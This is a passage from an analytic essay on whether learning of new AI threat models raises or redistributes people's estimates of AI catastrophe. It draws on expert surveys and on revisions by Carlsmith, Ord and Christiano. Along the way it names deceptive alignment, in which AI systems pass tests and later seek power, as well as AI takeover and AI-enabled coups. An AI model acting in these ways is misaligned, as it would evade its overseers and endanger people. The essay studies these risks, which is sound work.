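| Gradual disempowerment | January 2025 | Production web (2021) | Known idea with a new name and a broader argument | Thought a catastrophe required AI systems that seek power |
| AI-enabled coups | April 2025 | Work on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons (2018) | Refinement of misuse | Thought of misuse as terrorism or crime |

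Publication dates are therefore a poor guide to when people became aware of a scenario. Some people knew of it before publication. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, thank 13 people by name for comments on earlier versions, most of them AI safety researchers of the kind a survey on AI risk might well include. Others heard of it years later. Some read about it and then forgot it, which makes them unaware of it by Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition.

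A survey that mixes these people can produce results that fit no single pattern. Suppose Ana and Ben each initially put total AI risk at 10%, including 4% for "other". Ana has known about gradual disempowerment for years and counts it under "other". Ben has never thought of it, and his "other" covers only specific scenarios he has in mind. A new questionnaire then lists gradual disempowerment, and both give it 3%.

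Ana takes the 3 points from "other", so her total AI risk stays at 10%. Ben reduces everything else in proportion, so his total rises to 12.7%. Both follow the rule, but their average rises to 11.35%, which the rule predicts for neither of them.

### Overlapping scenarios

The threat models also overlap, as the people who described them often say. Christiano wrote that there "isn't a clean line" between a system pursuing a measurable target that no longer matches what people want and a system that was never pursuing the target. A gradual loss of control (the "whimper") can also lead to a sudden catastrophe (the "bang").

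An AI-enabled coup could lead to gradual disempowerment if the new rulers, who no longer needed soldiers or taxpayers, left more and more decisions to their AI systems. Gradual disempowerment could also come first, if years of automation removed the officials who might have stopped a coup. Or a deceptively aligned system might help a small group seize power and then keep it for itself.

When two scenarios can both happen, adding their probabilities counts the shared cases twice. The probability that at least one happens is

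P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose a forecaster gives coups a 4% chance and gradual disempowerment a 5% chance. Both estimates include a 2% chance that a coup leads to gradual disempowerment, so the chance of at least one of the two is 7% rather than 9%. She also gives an AI-assisted pandemic 2% and everything else 1%, so her total AI risk is 10%.

An early questionnaire lists only coups, pandemics and "other". A later one adds gradual disempowerment. Her beliefs stay the same throughout, but her answers depend on where she puts the 2% that fits two descriptions:

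| How she sorts the shared cases | Coup | Pandemic | Gradual disempowerment | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early questionnaire | 4% | 2% | – | 4% | 10% |
| By what happens first | 4% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| By how things end up | 2% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Half under each | 3% | 2% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Under both | 4% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 12% |
| Under both, then scaled down to 10% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 10% |

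If she sorts by what happens first, the probability of gradual disempowerment seems to have come entirely from "other". If she sorts by how things end up, it seems to have taken half of the coup scenario's probability. If she counts the shared cases under both and a researcher scales her answers down so that they add up to 10%, coups and pandemics each lose a sixth of their probability. Their ratio stays at 2 to 1, so she appears to have made room for a new scenario by shrinking the old ones in proportion, but that result comes only from the scaling.

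Several authors have tried to draw up categories that do not overlap. Critch and Russell use a decision tree to sort harms from AI, first by whether any single institution was mainly responsible for the technology and then by what its creators intended. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers futures in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone, and divides them by whether anyone intended to kill. If so, the intention might be that of a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself.

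These schemes put the production web and deceptive alignment in different categories, but they still need a rule for mixed cases, such as a general ordering a massacre and using an AI system that has its own reasons for carrying it out. The schemes also don't solve the problem for someone comparing old estimates, because the forecasters were not using these categories.

### Dividing the possibilities by how humanity survives

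*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) takes the opposite approach and classifies the ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If extremely powerful systems do arise, humanity could survive through alignment, where the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

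These can overlap too. Humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway, for instance. Cappelen and colleagues deal with this by taking the four in order and asking how likely each is to save humanity if all the earlier ones have failed. With t, c, a and o for those probabilities, the probability that AI destroys humanity is

P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

Someone who gives each a 50% chance gets 6.25%. The remaining 93.75% divides into 50% for technical plateau, 25% for cultural plateau, 12.5% for alignment and 6.25% for oversight. A ban on research that would have failed anyway counts only as a technical plateau, so nothing gets counted twice.

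Under this scheme, a new threat model changes the total by making one of the ways of surviving less likely to work, so it doesn't need its own category. Suppose the person who gave technical plateau 50% had assumed that only a superintelligent system could destroy humanity. After reading about gradual disempowerment, she decides that many weaker systems might be enough and lowers technical plateau to 40%. If her other answers stay the same, P(doom) rises to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

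In a published reply, Vredenburgh argues that the scheme handles this kind of risk badly because it assumes that humanity is safe from AI once progress hits a technical barrier. If the danger comes from the widespread use of AI in interconnected institutions, it could keep growing after progress stops. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can come from a gradual loss of resilience across many banks even if no single bank is powerful enough to cause one.

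Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their categories remain separate because they define "extremely powerful" as capable of threatening humanity's survival, so a technical plateau excludes systems that could together threaten it. But the person in the example would then have to know about gradual disempowerment to estimate the chance of a technical plateau correctly.

The scheme also leaves out some of what the threat models describe. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, but not "mere loss of control", where AI systems hold political power but people still run their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues regard a similar outcome, in which people stay wealthy but can no longer direct the economy, as an enormous loss of human potential. Most AI-enabled coups would not count as doom either, unless they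 led to something worse.

The list of survival stories may also be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues discuss several odd cases, such as hostile AI systems that fail to destroy humanity because they are fighting each other, and allow for an extra category, "other survival stories". Someone can overlook a way of surviving as well as a way of dying, and discovering a new way of surviving would lower her estimate of the probability of doom.

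Sorting by survival avoids double counting between threat models only because it does not separate them. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately set aside whether AI would destroy humanity through weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment. A forecaster who used their method before and after reading about gradual disempowerment could show that her estimate of total risk had risen from 6.25% to 7.5%, but not whether she now thought a sudden takeover was less likely.

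## Did estimates of total AI risk rise?

If a new scenario lies outside everything a person had considered, the rule requires her estimate of total AI risk to rise. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, before any of the five threat models had appeared under its present name, and still 5% in 2022 and 2023. But the median could have stayed at 5% even if many respondents had followed the rule. Some other estimates did rise, and faster AI progress could explain at least part of the increase.

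### The same median in three surveys

The research group AI Impacts first ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 researchers took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or, for the 2023 survey, in a leading journal.

Respondents had to assume that there would at some point be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

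The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, so researchers became less optimistic. We can't tell which outcomes they came to see as more likely, because medians for different categories don't have to add up to 100%.

Grace and colleagues also cite a separate survey from 2019, in which 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2%. AI researchers may have worried less that year, or the two samples of similar people may have differed by 3 percentage points for reasons unrelated to their view of AI. A 3-point difference is as large as the whole probability of scenario N in the earlier examples.

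In October 2025, Grace wrote in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods, that the 2024 results were "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. But the 2024 survey could not capture any reaction to *Gradual Disempowerment* or to Davidson and colleagues' work on coups, because both came out in 2025.

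### What a constant median can hide

Suppose the median respondent hears of one new scenario and gives it a 1% probability. By the formula for total risk, her estimate rises from 5% to 5.95%. If she rounds to the nearest multiple of five, she will still write 5%. She would have to give the new scenario more than 2.6% to write 10%. Three new scenarios at 1% each would raise her estimate to 7.8%, which she would round to 10%.

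A median can hide a large change in estimates. From 2022 to 2023, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

When most people choose round numbers, the median stays the same until enough of them change their answers, and then it jumps. In 2022, the median would have doubled if just over two more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%. In 2023, doubling it would have taken 12 in every hundred.

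Most respondents may never have heard of the new threat models. In 2023, only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The estimates of someone who has never come across deceptive alignment cannot show how people adjust their probabilities to include it.

Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. We would expect this if knowing more scenarios raised estimates of total risk, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Grace reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about AI risk gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group.

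### New respondents each time

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so estimates can change between years even if no one changed their mind. In 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The wider pool probably made little difference, since Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

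People dropping out may have mattered more. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about long-run impact, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who answered, that year's mean of 14% was too high. If they had all answered 0%, the mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023, so dropouts could account for at most about two-thirds of the fall.

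*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides a more extreme example of how much estimates depend on who answers. It reports a survey of an audience at Harvard, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The paper's explanations include the audience's choice to attend, a small change in the wording, the use of ranges instead of free numerical answers, and more than two years of AI progress. Because the two groups had little in common, a chart with 5% for 2023 and 50% for the Harvard event would misleadingly suggest an enormous rise in AI risk estimates.

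### A narrower question with a higher median

AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, giving each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. The broad version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A narrower version asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The third version added a 100-year limit to the broad question.

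| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome from losing control of AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the estimate in the third row should never exceed the one in the second. But the third row's median was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents is unlikely to explain the gap.

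The doubling exaggerates the difference, however. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrower one. The medians are 5% and 10% because the first share is below half and the second is above it. With samples of this size, a gap of up to about 5 points could easily arise by chance.

We therefore can't be confident that the narrower wording raised people's estimates. It should have lowered them, unless respondents thought losing control was the only way AI could cause extinction, but there is no sign that the estimates fell. Some people may also have read the narrower question as asking what would happen if humans were unable to control AI.

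The result fits the unpacking effect, because the narrower question names a way the outcome could happen. Comparing surveys from different years therefore requires checking whether the later survey named one that the earlier survey left out.

The question format also seems to affect the estimates. The broad extinction question had a mean of 16.2%, while "extremely bad" had a mean of 9% in the same year, even though respondents to the second question were told to assume that very powerful AI would exist. Partition dependence could explain this. If respondents divided probability equally among the options, they would give "extremely bad" 20%, since it is one of five categories, but would give extinction 50%, since the only alternative is no extinction. Some of the difference may be real, because the two outcomes are not quite the same.

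The public can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing example odds for other improbable events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but if they showed even a tiny fraction of that effect, it would be hard to detect a new scenario that added one percentage point to their estimates.

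### AI experts in 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two groups of experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The first took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The second belongs to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions.

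The 2022 medians come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. The 2026 medians come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the panel's ninth survey, or "wave", held from May 19 to June 10.

| Year | Forecasters | Assumption | Cause | Probability of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 AI experts | None | AI | 12% |
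| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | None | AI | 2.13% |
| 2026 | Panel experts | Slow AI progress | AI | 2% |
| 2026 | Panel experts | Rapid AI progress | AI | 10% |
| 2026 | Panel experts | Rapid AI progress | Any | 15% |

The experts' medians from 2022 and 2026 don't establish a trend, because the two groups estimated different things. The 2022 median of 12% is for total risk, allowing for every speed at which AI might develop. The 2026 medians of 2% and 10% assume that progress by 2030 turns out to be either slow, with AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

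Suppose a forecaster has always thought that the risk is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and that these are the only two possibilities. In 2022 she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, so her total risk estimate is 4%. By 2026 she gives it a 75% chance, so her total is 8%. Someone who compared her 2022 total with her 2026 estimate for rapid progress (10%) would think that her estimate had more than doubled, while someone who used her estimate for slow progress (2%) would think that it had halved.

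To calculate the total risk from the panel's conditional figures, we need to know how likely the experts thought each speed of progress was. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, reports that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk with moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

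That is below the 2022 figure of 12%, but it is weak evidence of a fall. The calculation combines average weights from one survey with median risks from another, and experts who think rapid progress is likely may also think it is especially dangerous. One reader of the post argued that the institute had misreported the answers about the three speeds. If so, the weights may also be wrong.

The tournament's follow-up survey gives a better idea of how much an assumption can change an estimate without anyone having discovered a new scenario. Among the AI experts who answered it, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 had been 2% in the tournament. When they had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, their median for extinction was 6%. For superforecasters, the median went from 0.225% to 1%. The follow-up also defined extinction less precisely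 and did not specify AI as the cause, but the main difference was the assumption about AGI.

The experts were also different. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to the tournament report as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many people in that movement worry about AI risk, so if the later panel recruited fewer experts from it, the panel's median could be lower even if no individual had become less worried.

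Forecasters may also disagree about which catastrophes count as AI catastrophes. In the 2026 survey, some panelists thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated causes such as nuclear war as separate. A forecaster who moved from the second view to the first would report a higher AI risk even if she thought every possible future was as likely as before.

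### Asking the same people again

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute again asked the same panelists what overall impact AI will have had on society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart, so any differences are changes of mind. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

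The averages rose slightly, but some participants' forecasts changed more, in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. A comparison of two separate samples could have shown the same small rise in the averages, but not these individual changes.

The question was about impact, which could be good or bad, so we can't tell from the answers whether the panelists' estimates of AI risk rose. Asking the same people again also doesn't separate awareness growth from ordinary learning, because during those nine months the panelists could have read about new scenarios, but they had also seen what newer AI systems could do.

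The Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing what happens when people hear about scenarios from others. Participants forecast in four stages, worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading others. Their arguments covered many ways AI might kill people, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, tiny robots and attacks on supply chains. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

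If many of these scenarios had been new to the participants and they had found them plausible, the rule would have required their estimates to go up. The lack of movement suggests that hearing a list of scenarios does not automatically raise people's estimates of total risk. But the experts probably knew most of the scenarios already, and a superforecaster who heard of one for the first time may have given it almost no probability. Participants also described the process as tiring, and they sometimes waited more than a week for comments on their forecasts. Some may never have seriously considered what their teammates wrote.

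### Carlsmith's revision

We can also compare the same person over time when a forecaster revises a published estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the best-known estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, released in April 2021. He estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note to the abstract raising his estimate to over 10%.

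The note doesn't give a reason, but his original calculation helps to narrow down the possibilities. Carlsmith broke the risk into a series of steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Hadshar lists the first four:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
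| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% |

Multiplying these gives about 13.5%. The remaining steps, from great damage to an existential catastrophe, reduce it to about 5%.

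Faster AI progress would most directly affect the first step. Even if Carlsmith had become certain by May 2022 that people would be able to build such systems by 2070, raising that step's probability from 65% to 100% would increase the total from 5% to only 7.7%, with the other steps unchanged. He must therefore have become more pessimistic about some later step or changed how he reached his estimate.

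Faster progress could also have affected the estimates for the later steps, by leaving less time to make the systems safe. So could a new description of how things might go wrong. For example, someone who had just understood deceptive alignment might raise their estimate for the third or fourth step, because a system could behave well in tests and still seek power later. We can't tell which of these affected Carlsmith's estimates.

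His estimate also covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power in unintended ways. Learning that people could carry out a coup with obedient AI systems could therefore raise his total AI risk without raising this number. If anything, the rule would require the number to fall slightly, so adding another scenario cannot alone explain the rise to over 10%.

### Faster progress and new scenarios

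Researchers came to expect faster AI progress over this period. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey, they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047. This change affects any estimate with a deadline, such as the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. Powerful AI becomes more likely to exist before the deadline, and if it does, it has more years in which to cause a catastrophe.

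In the ninth wave of the expert panel, the median risk estimate was 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. The same experts gave both answers, so the difference did not require any new discovery. This suggests that the expected speed of progress could have a large effect on risk estimates. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

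The forecaster whose total rose from 4% to 8% because she became more confident of rapid progress would have had to give new scenarios a combined probability of about 4.2% to reach 8% from awareness growth alone. That is possible, but if she gave each one 1%, she would have needed to discover more than four of them. Many AI safety researchers already knew most of the published scenarios in some form.

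Respondents to the AI Impacts question about long-run impact have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and the question has no deadline. So an earlier arrival date should affect their answers only if it makes the technology more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time to prepare. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected date moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. Either respondents saw little connection between speed and danger, or something else made them more optimistic, or the 2023 sample was less worried to begin with.

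This makes the constant median slightly more informative about new scenarios than a constant median for "catastrophe by 2100" would be. If the threat models published between 2019 and 2021 had greatly increased the risk that AI researchers saw in advanced AI, the median for this question should have risen even without faster progress. It did not, but that may only be because few respondents had read about those threat models.

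Questions about mass death can also miss concern about gradual disempowerment and coups, since neither has to kill close to 10% of humanity. An expert on the panel could hear of both scenarios, consider them likely and barely change her answer about mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately whether democracies would become authoritarian, and the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies would do so by 2040 if progress is rapid. The institute's summary of the experts' reasons mentions surveillance, censorship and repression, which were already familiar concerns, though the estimate could also reflect concern about AI-enabled coups.

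Faster progress is therefore a better-supported explanation than new scenarios for a rise in estimates of mass death by a fixed date. The experts' estimates depended strongly on the speed of progress, while participants in the Persuasion Tournament mostly kept theirs after hearing about many different scenarios. New scenarios could have mattered more for estimates that include a permanent loss of human influence, but no survey that covered this before 2025 was repeated with the same people afterwards.

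## Did new scenarios take probability from older ones or from "other"?

To see where a new scenario's probability came from, we would need one person's estimates for two older scenarios and "other", before and after she heard of the new one. Nobody appears to have published such estimates for AI risk. The closest evidence is a 2020 survey in which 69% of AI safety and governance researchers said they had lowered their estimate for the field's original scenario, a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. This looks like displacement, but reverse Bayesianism and ordinary learning would also predict it.

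### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, as they report in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), sent an online survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance. Of these, 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated how probable it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause:

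| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Part 2 of "What failure looks like" | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence for good |
| Part 1 of "What failure looks like" | Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence |
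| War | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened, or not have been catastrophic, without AI |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, other than in such a war |

The first scenario is named after Bostrom's book, and Parts 1 and 2 are Christiano's "whimper" and "bang". Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

Respondents' median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". The median total for the first three scenarios, in which AI systems with the wrong goals end up in control, was 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

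Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. About two-thirds gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, yet every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also unsure of their estimates, with a median confidence rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

If everyone divided the probability equally among the six options, each would get 16.7%, and the averages for the named scenarios are all close to that. Partition dependence may therefore have moved some answers towards equal shares, but it can't be the whole explanation, because few individuals gave nearly equal shares.

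Clarke and colleagues tried to limit double counting by excluding from Part 1 any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also happened, so a gradual loss of influence that ended in a takeover did not count toward Part 1. They also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This rule probably made the estimates more considered, but it removed the answers of people who had only just become aware of a scenario, and those answers would be the most useful for testing reverse Bayesianism.

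### Why so many lowered "Superintelligence"

Of the respondents, 69% also said their estimate for "Superintelligence" had gone down since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues wrote that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The blogger Scott Alexander concluded from the survey, in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, that researchers' concerns had "diversified a lot".

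Suppose a researcher starts with 12% for total AI risk, made up of 6% for "Superintelligence", 2% for misuse and 4% for "other". Her estimates might then change in four ways. In the first two rows after the starting point, she hears of a new scenario and gives it 3%. In the next, she hears of no new scenario but sees evidence that AI will improve gradually, which halves the probability of "Superintelligence" relative to everything else. In the last, she hears of the new scenario and takes its 3 percentage points from "other".

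| | No catastrophe | "Superintelligence" | Misuse | New scenario | Other | "Superintelligence", given a catastrophe | Misuse, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 88% | 6% | 2% | – | 4% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Reduces everything in proportion | 85.4% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 3% | 3.9% | 39.8% | 13.3% |
| Takes it from "Superintelligence" | 88% | 3% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 25% | 16.7% |
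| Sees evidence only | 90.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% | – | 4.1% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Takes it from "other" | 88% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 50% | 16.7% |

Proportional rescaling, displacement and ordinary evidence would all lower the probability of "Superintelligence". It stays the same only if "other" supplies all the probability for the new scenarios. So the 69% is some evidence that "other" was not the only estimate to change for most of these researchers, but it does not distinguish between the three remaining explanations.

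The missing figure is the change in a second old scenario, such as misuse. Misuse's share of catastrophes falls under proportional rescaling, stays the same under displacement and rises under the evidence. Its absolute probability moves only between 1.9% and 2.1%, a difference much too small to detect.

Even that figure would not show whether a researcher had followed the rule, because she could both see the evidence and hear of the new scenario. Suppose the evidence first moves her to 90.7% for no catastrophe, 3.1% for "Superintelligence", 2.1% for misuse and 4.1% for "other". She then gives the new scenario 3% and multiplies everything else by 0.97, as the rule requires. Her old estimates become about 88%, 3%, 2% and 4%, which, with the new scenario's 3%, match the row for displacement. Estimates for a second old scenario could show that something besides the rule had changed her numbers,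 but only a record of when each number changed could show whether she had broken the rule.

Both kinds of change were probably happening. By 2020, critics had attacked Bostrom and Yudkowsky's original arguments, and other researchers had proposed alternative scenarios. Readers of this debate would have met new scenarios and objections to sudden takeover at about the same time, sometimes in the same blog post.

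### Direction without size

In their summary, Clarke and colleagues did not specify whether respondents were thinking of the absolute probability of "Superintelligence" or of its share of catastrophes. The difference matters because, under proportional rescaling, the researcher in the example lowers the absolute probability by only 0.2 points but the share by 10 points. She would hardly notice a 0.2-point change, let alone remember it years later. If respondents meant the absolute probability, proportional rescaling poorly explains the 69% unless they gave the new scenarios a great deal of probability.

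The size of the fall would be more informative than its direction. Under the simplest form of the rule, the old possibilities had the same ratios to each other before the new ones were added. If each named scenario averages 16%, "other" averages 25%, and only Christiano's two scenarios were new, "Superintelligence" would have had 16 parts out of 73, or about 22%, with war, misuse and "other" making up the rest. If war and misuse were also new, it would have had 16 out of 41, or 39%. These figures are rough because group averages don't preserve ratios exactly.

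Many researchers probably started far above 39%, because sudden takeover was the scenario that had brought people into the field. Someone who lowered "Superintelligence" from 80% to 16% cut it to a fifth of its original probability. By the same rule, her "other" must also have fallen to a fifth, so if it is now 25%, it must have started at 125%, which is impossible. She must have lowered "Superintelligence" for some further reason, or treated "other" as a residual that could grow. Clarke and colleagues published the share of respondents who had lowered their estimate, but no starting estimates, so we can't do this calculation for their respondents.

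Clarke and colleagues suggest that respondents may have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first. They add that the fall doesn't necessarily mean respondents found it less plausible that AI capabilities would increase very rapidly (a "fast takeoff").

If this explanation is right, the old scenarios would lose probability according to when they were due to happen, because a catastrophe that strikes early prevents later ones. Suppose a researcher comes to think there is a 20% chance that a war will destroy civilisation before superintelligent systems exist. She should cut her estimate for "Superintelligence" by a fifth, but she has no reason to cut her estimate for a pandemic that would come before the war. The ratio between the two estimates would then change. This would be a sensible response to a new scenario, but it departs from proportional rescaling.

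The timing of respondents' entry into the field could also explain part of the result. People tend to join a field when they find its central argument most convincing, so their first-year estimates may have been unusually high. If so, many of those estimates would have come down even without new scenarios or strong new evidence. Respondents also had to remember what they used to think, and someone who now finds sudden takeover old-fashioned may exaggerate how firmly she once believed in it.

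It would help to know what year each respondent started. Someone who joined in 2014 had seen nearly every scenario on the list introduced, while someone who joined in 2019 had probably heard of most of them within a few months. If new scenarios caused the falls, people who joined earlier should have reported falls more often. But those people had also seen more evidence, so this comparison would be suggestive at best.

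The answers to the main question count slightly against the idea that a single newer scenario replaced "Superintelligence". If researchers had swapped one for the other at different speeds, those who still gave a lot to "Superintelligence" should have given little to its replacement, but Clarke and colleagues found only weak correlations between scenarios. Some negative correlation is inevitable when answers have to add up to 100%. With six options that vary equally, the average between pairs is −0.2 even if no two have any special connection. The weak correlations are also consistent with "Superintelligence" losing probability to several scenarios at once, and the one-hour rule may have weakened them.

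### Ord's estimate after the classic scenario weakened

When a forecaster publishes a breakdown twice, the two can be compared without relying on memory. The philosopher Toby Ord published one of the best-known breakdowns in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *Critical Review of The Precipice* summarises it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, or about 17%. Unaligned AI accounted for about 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics for 3. Most of the rest came from two catch-all categories for risks from human activity, "unforeseen" and "other".

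In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord returned to four of the risks. He repeated his old figures of 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. He said none had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

This is striking because Ord had also become less confident that the AI scenario he focused on in 2020 still applied. In that scenario, the classic one from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an AI system pursues goals of its own. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents trained to win games. By 2024 they were language models, which don't inherently pursue goals, so the scenario "doesn't directly apply". He called this "a big deal", although he expected people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents.

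Ord never divided his 1 in 10 estimate into scenarios, so we can't tell whether another scenario replaced the classic one. If the classic scenario became less likely and the total stayed the same, some other route to an AI catastrophe may have gained the probability it lost, which would resemble displacement. But Ord's reasons for leaving the total unchanged concern events, not scenarios. He thinks the shift to language models had mixed effects, competition between the largest technology companies made matters worse, and governments' new interest in AI safety made them better.

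Ord's rounding would also have hidden a large change. He usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". On a logarithmic scale, anything from about 3% to about 32% rounds to 1 in 10, so Ord could have added several new AI scenarios at 3% each and still written the same figure.

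Ord's catch-all categories don't settle the question either, because he gave no new figures for "unforeseen" or "other" risks in 2024, and both covered all kinds of human activity, not just AI. Someone who kept Ord's table and then heard about AI-enabled coups would have to decide whether to count them under "unaligned AI", since the systems in a coup may do exactly what their owners want. If she decided not to, she would take their probability from "other", and her estimate for unaligned AI would stay the same even though she now thought catastrophes involving AI were more likely.

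### Christiano's breakdowns

Christiano himself described two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey. In 2023 he published probabilities, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turned into diagrams. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by even smarter systems that AI builds.

He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. If every takeover counts as messing up the future, this leaves about 24 percentage points for failures without a takeover, which is more than he gave to takeover. Those 24 points are a kind of catch-all that could include wars, bad political decisions and routes nobody has described.

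In September 2026 he gave new figures for loss of control when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he spoke about takeover again in November:

| Date | What the estimate covers | Time allowed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Takeover by AI systems that humans build | No fixed date | 15% |
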